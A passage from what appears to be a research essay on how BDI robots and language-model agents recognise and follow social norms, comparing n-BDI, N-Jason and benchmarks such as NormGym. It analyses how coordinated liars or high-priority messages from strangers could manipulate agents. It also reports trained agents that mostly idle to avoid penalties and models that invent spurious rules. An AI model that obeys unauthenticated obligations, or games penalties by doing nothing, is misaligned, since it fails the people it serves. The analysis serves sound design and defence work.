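| N-Jason | signs in, if it has time | finds no matching plan and ignores the obligation |
| Inferred norms | signs in, if it recognises what others do at the desk | as on the first day |

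The robot with built-in norms takes the lift on both days, until its programmer hears of the rule and rewrites the delivery plan. The new wording makes no difference to her, because she would see that "register" means the same as "sign in".

The n-BDI robot stores the norm. It is certain that it is a visitor and that it is inside the building, so it produces a detached norm whose degree equals the salience, say 0.8. (This requires its designer to have added a rule for cases with only one expert.) It then compares obeying with disobeying. If it knows of no consequences that it cares about, both averages are zero, so its willingness is zero and it doesn't sign in. This is a serious weakness, because an agent is especially unlikely to know the consequences of a norm that nobody foresaw.

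Suppose the message also names the sanction, and r7 wants to avoid an escort to the door with degree 0.6. Its willingness is then

0 − (0 − 0.6)/(1 + 1) = 0.3

and it gets a desire of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to sign in, for which it has a plan. On the second day the calculation is the same, but the result is a desire of 0.24 to register, and r7 has no plan with that goal. A count-as rule would solve the problem. If the desk also announces that sending a code counts as registering in this building, r7 gets a desire of 0.24 to send its code, which it knows how to do.

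The N-Jason robot does not need a reason to comply. On the first day it matches the obligation to its plan, checks that it has time and signs in. But it works in order of deadline, so it may sign in too late. If the parcel is due before the obligation, it delivers the parcel first and signs in on its way out. On the second day it finds no plan for register(b1), so it stores the obligation as a belief and takes the lift without registering.

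The robot that infers norms ignores the messages, so the new wording doesn't affect it, but it may misinterpret what it sees. For example, it may see other robots stop at the desk without detecting the codes they send. It could then conclude that visitors must stop at the desk, and do so itself without signing in.

On the second day, a robot with van Riemsdijk and colleagues' layer would face a norm that requires registering before taking the lift, but it has no action called "register". It would therefore stay in the lobby indefinitely, avoiding trespass but never delivering the parcel.

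### Matching norms to actions with language models

A language model can often match phrases that mean the same thing in context, such as "register" and "sign in". *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, a BDI design that stores beliefs as ordinary sentences. Developers write its plans in a restricted form of natural language, and a language model checks whether the agent's beliefs imply a plan's conditions. A similar check could match "visitors must register" with a plan called "sign in at the desk", but it could also wrongly match "visitors must sign" with a plan for getting a customer's signature.

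*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) adds that using a language model would remove the need to translate each norm into logic by hand. If an agent had no suitable plan, a model might write one. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) lists work on generating plans for a BDI agent's abstract goals in this way.

No one seems to have directly tested whether a model can match a stated norm to a BDI agent's plan library. The closest tests give a language model a norm and a fixed set of actions.

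Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, built 550 simulated everyday scenes, each with an ordinary goal that the agent can reach either properly or by breaking a norm. They showed each scene to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, together with the goal and a list of high-level actions, and asked for a plan. Every scene has at least one solution that reaches the goal and respects the norm. The averages for the three models were:

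| What the model is told about the norm | Plan complies | Plan complies and reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| A broad category, such as "traffic rules" | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| The rule itself | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Even when given the rule, the models broke it or failed at the task in almost half the trials. Stating the rule raised compliance from 0.7% to 71.3% for staying out of private rooms, but only from 0% to 42.7% for washing used dishes and from 0% to 50% for returning shared objects. Norms that require an extra step may be harder to fit into a plan than norms that only rule something out, though three tasks are not much evidence.

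The reasons for failure changed as well. The models failed to identify the norm in 47.3% of trials without guidance and in 12.5% when they had the rule. But the share of trials in which they sacrificed either the goal or the norm for the other rose from 6.8% to 21.9%.

Zhao and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro five general norms retrieved from a large database, which raised its compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. When they instead described the relevant objects and their positions, without stating any norm, compliance rose to 67.1%, close to the 70.4% it reached when they stated the rule. The model's main difficulty seems to have been noticing what in the scene was relevant.

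The norms in *NormGym* are arbitrary, so no designer could have prepared for them. For example, a community may allow only certain exit doors or make its members queue in a zigzag. When GPT-5.6 Sol knew the norm, it completed its task without a violation in 90.7% of episodes. Its success rate was 100% on norms about where an agent may go and 84.8% on norms about how or when to move. These results are much better than those in the simulated scenes, but GPT-5.6 Sol is a newer model, and it had an exact symbolic description of a grid on which it could only move or wait.

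A conventional planner given the formalized norm succeeded in every episode. This suggests having a language model translate a norm once and a planner follow it from then on, though an error in the translation would affect every trip.

### What the programmer can still check

The more an agent can do with unforeseen norms, the less its programmer can check before releasing it. If r7 edits its plan library, it no longer uses the library she tested. If it runs on N-Jason, she has to consider what each plan would do with values chosen by a stranger. For example, the pub robot's movement plan, which is harmless when given a table's coordinates, is dangerous when given a stairwell's.

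The programmer could recover some control by limiting which norms the agent accepts. As soon as a norm arrives, r7 can tell from its form whether it only forbids actions. If r7 accepted only norms of this kind, and always waited when they forbade everything it would have chosen, a bad norm could at worst halt it or keep it from doing something useful. Even a halt does harm if r7 is in front of a fire door. Obligations are riskier because they make the agent start something. The programmer could mark the plans that outsiders may trigger, and include signing in but not opening the parcel compartment. The agent would then miss some norms it could have followed, but she would have fewer plans to check against strangers' requests.

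She can't check a language model's judgements in the same way. She can measure its success rate in tests, but that rate may not hold for norms unlike those tested. It would be safer to use the model only to propose matches. For example, it could propose once that "register" means signIn(B), and r7 could store the pair and proceed as an N-Jason agent would. If the match were wrong, r7 would use the same wrong plan every time, which would at least be easy to notice.

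## Which evidence of a norm can be trusted, statements or conduct?

A sign in the lobby of r7's building reads "Visitors must sign in". It may be a prank, a previous tenant may have left it there, or the rule may be real but nobody has followed it for years. Suppose r7 watches the visitors instead and sees nine out of ten stop at the desk. They may be signing in because they have to, but they may also be picking up maps or following whoever came in before them.

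The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms, summarised in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), helps to explain why both statements and conduct can mislead. A person follows a social norm because she expects enough other people to follow it, and also expects them to think that she should and perhaps to punish her if she doesn't. A convention carries no expectation of punishment. By counting visitors at the desk, r7 learns how many people do something, but not whether anyone thinks they ought to. From a statement, it learns only what somebody says people ought to do. A reprimand is especially useful because it is conduct that reveals what people expect of each other.

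Bicchieri's account fits unwritten norms, but a formal rule is in force because the managers decided on it, even if every visitor walks past the desk. Their decision also settles institutional facts, such as what counts as signing in. When r7 receives a message about either, it needs to know whether the message comes from the managers and is still current. If another robot tells r7 that robots here queue on the left, however, it is only reporting a custom, which r7 can check by watching the queue.

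### Outvoting an honest expert

An n-BDI agent has two defences against bad information, a validity threshold for messages and a lower weight for experts who disagree with the others. Criado and colleagues do not specify how to calculate validity, and even a perfectly valid message can contain a lie, so the agent depends on the weighting for protection against lies.

Suppose the norm about risky rescues is in force and an honest expert gives it a salience of 0.8. Two dishonest experts report 0, the value that signals abolition. Each of them agrees with the other and differs from the honest expert by 0.8, an average difference of 0.4, so each gets a reliability of 0.6. The honest expert differs from both by 0.8 and gets a reliability of 0.2:

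salience = (0.8 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.6) / (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 0.16 / 1.4 ≈ 0.11

A plain average would have been 0.27, so the defence against unreliable experts makes the lie more effective. The defence does work when liars are a minority. If two honest experts report 0.8 and one liar reports 0, the result is 0.69, compared with a plain average of 0.53. But the result would also be 0.69 if the two experts reporting 0.8 had invented the norm and the third was telling the truth. The formula gives more weight to reports that agree, and liars can coordinate their reports.

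Honest experts can also mislead the agent. If the fire service brings back a norm it had abolished and only one expert has heard, the other two will keep reporting 0 and the result will again be 0.11. The agent also keeps each expert's latest opinion until that expert sends a new one, so the last opinion of an instructor who retired two years ago counts as much as one a brigade leader sent this morning. A designer could fix this by giving older opinions less weight.

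The weighting method comes from García and colleagues, whose version also includes how much each expert knows. Criado and colleagues leave this out by assuming that all experts are equally knowledgeable. Including expertise again would help, but perhaps not enough. If the agent multiplied reliability by expertise, the honest expert would need six times the expertise of each liar to raise the salience to 0.4, half of what she reported.

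The method also assumes that the experts are independent, which institutions often are not. Darius and colleagues discuss SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, whose risk assessments could reach other agencies, such as the tax authorities. An agency that receives one typically sees only the label "high risk", without the data or model behind it. If its own system uses similar data, it will probably reach the same result, and the agency may take this as confirmation. Darius and colleagues use SyRI to introduce a scenario about future welfare systems made up of interacting agents, so much of what they describe has not happened. But n-BDI already has the same statistical problem. If three experts have all read the same outdated bulletin, they agree completely, and the agent gives each the maximum reliability of 1.

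### What an N-Jason agent takes on trust

Before acting on an obligation, an N-Jason agent checks only that it has a suitable plan and enough time. It doesn't compare sources, and Lee and colleagues include no test of whether the sender has authority over the agent or whether the obligation comes from a real rule.

The sender also sets the priority, so anyone able to send the pub robot an obligation could choose one high enough to make it drop orders whenever it was short of time. An n-BDI agent is harder to manipulate, because liars must outvote the honest experts to change a norm's salience, and the agent still compares the consequences of obeying and disobeying before it acts.

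Winikoff and colleagues point out that N-2APL, the earlier language whose approach Lee and colleagues extended, assumes a known order of priority among goals and sanctions. Because the agent's own programmer supplies that order, a stranger can't change it by sending a bigger number. An N-Jason programmer could get some of this protection by capping the priority each sender can assign. For example, the fire service could send priorities up to 100, but the pub's cleaning system only up to 15. The robot would then need to identify the sender of each message reliably.

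An obligation that already applies to a particular case is also harder to check than a general rule. Suppose a faulty sensor reports that r7 has entered the building when it is still in the car park. The institution applies its rules correctly and sends r7 an obligation to sign in. If r7 had the rule, with its activation condition, it could notice that it was not inside. An N-Jason agent receives only the obligation, so it doesn't know that its location matters. A facility for querying the institution, like the one Balke and colleagues built, could at least let r7 find out which building the institution has it recorded in.

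| Design | What the agent checks | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| n-BDI | whether the message is valid, how far the experts agree, and whether obeying looks better than disobeying | that the experts are honest, independent, equally knowledgeable and up to date |
| N-Jason | whether it has a suitable plan, and time for it alongside more important work | that the sender has authority, that a real rule applies and that the priority is fair |

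### Learning arbitrary norms by watching

An agent that relies on conduct avoids these problems but has to separate norms from habits. Two groups of researchers tested this in the autumn of 2026 with agents run by language models. These agents face the same inference problem as BDI agents, but they are not BDI agents themselves, because they have no plan library and no separate stores of desires and intentions.

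*NormGym*, from November, puts a newcomer in a simulated café with five to nine other agents, each controlled by a simple planning program. All but one of these agents follow a hidden norm. The exception takes the shortest route, even when that breaks the norm. A red X marks any agent that breaks the norm. The 50 norms are arbitrary, and a model could not recall any of them from its training. One norm allows agents to move only on even-numbered turns, and another requires them to fill the seats in a fixed order.

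The newcomer spends 200 steps running errands in the café, and at each step it can revise a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. The researchers then freeze the final statement and test the newcomer in three new episodes in the café and three in another setting, such as a library or a bank, for a total of 300 test episodes across 50 norms. In each episode the shortest route breaks the norm, so an agent that doesn't know the norm can't comply by luck. An episode counts as a joint success if the newcomer completes its whole task without any violations.

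| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four smaller open models (Ministral-3-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Llama-3.2-11B) never got above 4%. *NormGym* has no results for the newer models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released.

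GPT-5.6 Sol does 47 points better in the café when it knows the norm, so its main difficulty is finding the norm rather than obeying it. The researchers didn't run this control for Opus 5, but it achieved 95.7% of its task goals, so the errands themselves were clearly not the problem.

The human result doesn't show whether an average person would beat Opus 5, because the researchers report only the best performance, to show that the tasks are solvable. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, or about four people per norm. The models' scores are also less precise than you would expect from 300 episodes, because each model learned each norm only once. If all three café tests of a norm always had the same outcome, the margin of error on Opus 5's score would be about 14 points either way, so its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could be partly luck.

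### Learning from one's own punishments

The models' statements of the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other social groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents came closer than that 173 times without getting a red X, but the model gave up the idea only after it received a penalty itself.

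One of those 173 unpunished moves should have been enough to rule out the supposed norm, because every violation in the café leads to a sanction. An observer that used Bayesian inference with the correct sanction rate would have rejected the norm after the first such move.

The test may exaggerate how much more a model learns from its own sanctions than from other agents'. According to the paper's appendix, the newcomer's prompt describes its own sanctions in words, while other agents' sanctions appear as red crosses in a picture of the café. The record of recent steps also notes only whether the newcomer was sanctioned. A model that reads text better than pictures would learn more from its own sanctions, even if it gave equal weight to everyone's. Repeating the test with all sanctions listed in the text would show how much of the difference remains.

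Most of the learning happened in the first 50 steps. After that, the stronger models kept breaking norms and receiving sanctions, but their statements of the norm barely improved. Many of these statements also contained rules that didn't exist. Opus 5 often listed four or more rules for a community that had one, and 43% of the rules it listed were spurious. For example, it worked out how a queue bent to the left but added a required exit route and forbidden areas. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer in the orchard, which used a very different method, also acquired false rules and ended up with more of them than true ones.

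Training helped only a little. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Before training, it never succeeded. The best method trained it both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm, which raised joint success in the café to 13.7%. That is seven successes in 51 episodes, three for each of the 17 norms, so the ranking of the training methods depends on a few episodes. The same model became much better at the training exercises, judging other agents' moves correctly 83.6% of the time, but its statements of the norm still hardly changed when it watched others.

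The researchers also trained agents by trial and error, for a million steps on each norm. These agents succeeded in only 8% to 13% of café episodes. They chose to wait in more than half of their steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they did nothing else. Penalties alone had mostly taught them to avoid violations and collisions by waiting. When the researchers removed those penalties, the same kinds of agent completed nearly every task in the café but usually broke the norm.

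### Copying habits along with the norm

An agent could score well in the café just by copying what everyone does. To check for this, the researchers took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents a harmless habit, such as pausing after every move. Nobody received a sanction for ignoring the habit. The model kept its perfect score on six of the norms. On one of the other two, a ban on leaving by the bottom door, it mistook the pauses for a rule about queueing and giving way.

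This suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol does more than imitate, at least on norms it finds easy. The researchers chose the eight because the model had scored perfectly on them, so the test provides little evidence about norms it only partly understood. Its score was also likely to drop somewhat on a second attempt, even without the habits.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues found far more copying in *Reading the Room* (October 2026). In their experiments, a newcomer joins two other language-model agents to discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. The other agents follow one of 48 arbitrary norms, such as including a lightning symbol in every message or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". They share their reasoning with the newcomer if its message follows the norm, and otherwise reply only "No response." The newcomer mostly observes at first and takes part more often over the course of 50 questions.

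The newcomer was a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and the other agents ran on GPT-5 nano. With only a memory of its last ten discussions, the newcomer rarely followed the norm and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. Using Claude Sonnet in this memory-only set-up made little difference. Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory isn't enough and that an agent needs a separate component for norms.

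That conclusion may be too strong. The memory-only version's instructions encourage the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart a discussion when others won't engage, but they don't mention that the group has a norm. Three of the four added components include instructions to look for one, so part of the improvement may come from telling the model what to look for. BDI designers already do this when they give an agent a store for norms.

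The four components rewrite the newcomer's messages before it sends them. One matches the style of past conversations, and another first describes the norm and then applies the description. A third compares messages that got replies with messages that didn't, and the last tries to work out what each other agent believes. Wynn and colleagues ran the components on three models. With Gemma 4 31B, the newcomer's messages followed the norm 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 35.8% with Qwen3 8B and 34.5% with GPT-5 nano. They did not run the components on any of the most capable models of 2026.

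The results also varied for reasons that have little to do with understanding norms. The component that first describes the norm scored 63.3% with Gemma 4 31B but only 5.9% with Qwen3 8B. When the norm was to begin messages with a made-up word, the component that matches style, running on Qwen3 8B, did so 62% of the time for "gramblix" but only 1.6% of the time for "zorbax". Including a check mark was easy, but using the word "true" exactly twice was very hard. Some of these failures are in carrying out the norm, since an agent can know that it must use a word exactly twice and still lose count.

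Wynn and colleagues tested whether the newcomer could tell norms from habits by giving individual agents quirks that nobody enforced, such as adding a star or the word "velmish". The newcomer copied them, and versions that followed the norm more often also copied more quirks. In one case the norm was to include a lightning symbol, but the component's description of it also listed the star, "velmish" and the word "side". In another case the description named only "velmish" and left out the real norm. Components that took refusals into account reduced the copying but did not eliminate it.

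Copying everything can be sensible. If adding a star does no harm and leaving out the wrong symbol means exclusion, a cautious newcomer should include both. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave copying a downside by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet or laying out the reasoning in twelve numbered steps. In psychologists' experiments, children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three models, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues infer that the newcomer kept copying and had too little room left for the norm or the answer. The word limit alone could have caused some of the drop, so a comparison with the same limit but no long-winded quirks would make the inference safer.

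The two experiments differ too much to show whether more capable models copy less. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the models in the discussion experiment, but it also had an easier problem. In the café, a red X appears immediately after the forbidden move, while a newcomer in the discussion that gets "No response." has to work out which part of a whole message was wrong.

### Using sanctions as evidence

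A norm and a habit can look identical as long as everyone keeps to them. They differ when somebody deviates, because people may object to a breach of a norm but have no reason to object to a break from habit. A BDI agent that infers norms should therefore consider how others react to deviations, including when they don't react, as Cranefield and colleagues' Bayesian observer does.

If nobody breaks a suspected norm, the agent could break it itself to see whether anyone objects. Suppose r7 thinks there is a 50% chance that greeting the guard is a norm. A greeting takes one minute, and a reprimand would delay r7 by 20 minutes, so the expected delay from skipping the greeting once is 0.5 × 20 = 10 minutes. There is also a 50% chance that nobody objects, in which case r7 can skip the greeting on every later visit and save a minute each time. The test therefore saves time on average if r7 expects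 more than 20 further visits, assuming that the guard always objects to a breach. Testing a norm that protects people, such as keeping the fire doors clear, would be reckless, and asking the guard would usually be quicker.

Conduct can be faked too. A rival company, for example, could send robots to queue on the wrong side, or have one scold another in front of r7. But staging behaviour takes more effort than sending a message, and the company would have to keep it up for as long as r7 was watching. This makes conduct better evidence than statements, though not decisively so.

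### Checking what agents say against what they do

A Bayesian observer can treat a statement as one more observation. Take the lawn from the earlier example, where r7 starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a norm forbids crossing the grass. Suppose half of the lawns with such a norm have a sign, and so do 1% of the lawns without one, because nobody took an old sign down. Seeing a sign multiplies the odds by 50 and raises the probability of the norm from 1% to 34%. What r7 sees next makes a large difference:

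| What r7 sees | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|
| Sign only | 34% |
| Five walkers keep to the path, no sign | 9% |
| Sign, and five walkers keep to the path | 83% |
| Sign, and one walker crosses without objection | 3% |

Neither the sign nor the five walkers alone would convince r7, but together they nearly do. The last row shows how quickly conduct can discredit a statement if people usually object to violations.

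An EMIL-A agent recognizes a norm only when it has both a statement about what one must do and enough compliance. This keeps it from mistaking a single liar's claim or a mere habit for a norm. But its fixed threshold is crude, because the agent gives no extra weight to a speaker with authority.

The threshold also fails for new norms. On the day the managers introduce sign-in, no visitor has complied yet, so an agent that waits for 60% compliance won't comply either. If every visitor were such an agent, the norm would never take hold. In an emergency, waiting could be fatal. If the fire alarm went off in the pub, a robot that first checked whether others were leaving would stay as long as they did, and if they were all robots of the same kind, none would leave. An agent should therefore not wait for others to comply before accepting an evacuation order from a verified source.

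n-BDI has an obvious place for such a check. Criado and colleagues distinguish explicit information about norms, which arrives in messages, from implicit information, which the agent gets by observing actions. Their agent uses only messages, but a designer could add an observer inside the agent that reports the share of others who comply, as if it were another expert. Suppose 90% of firemen leave when a rescue becomes too risky. With the two liars and the honest expert from before, an observer's report of 0.9 would raise the salience from 0.11 to 0.41.

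This is an improvement, but the observer has only one vote. With four liars instead of two, the result would fall to 0.16. The share of agents that comply also doesn't measure a norm's importance, since nearly everyone may follow a trivial norm.

It would be better to check the experts' reports against observed conduct. Suppose an expert reports that a norm no longer exists, and the agent then sees three people reprimanded for breaking it. The agent could trust all of that expert's later reports less, however many other experts agree with them. Liars could then no longer gain credibility just by agreeing with each other. They would have to be right about things the agent can see for itself, though they could still use the credibility they gained that way to support an important lie later.
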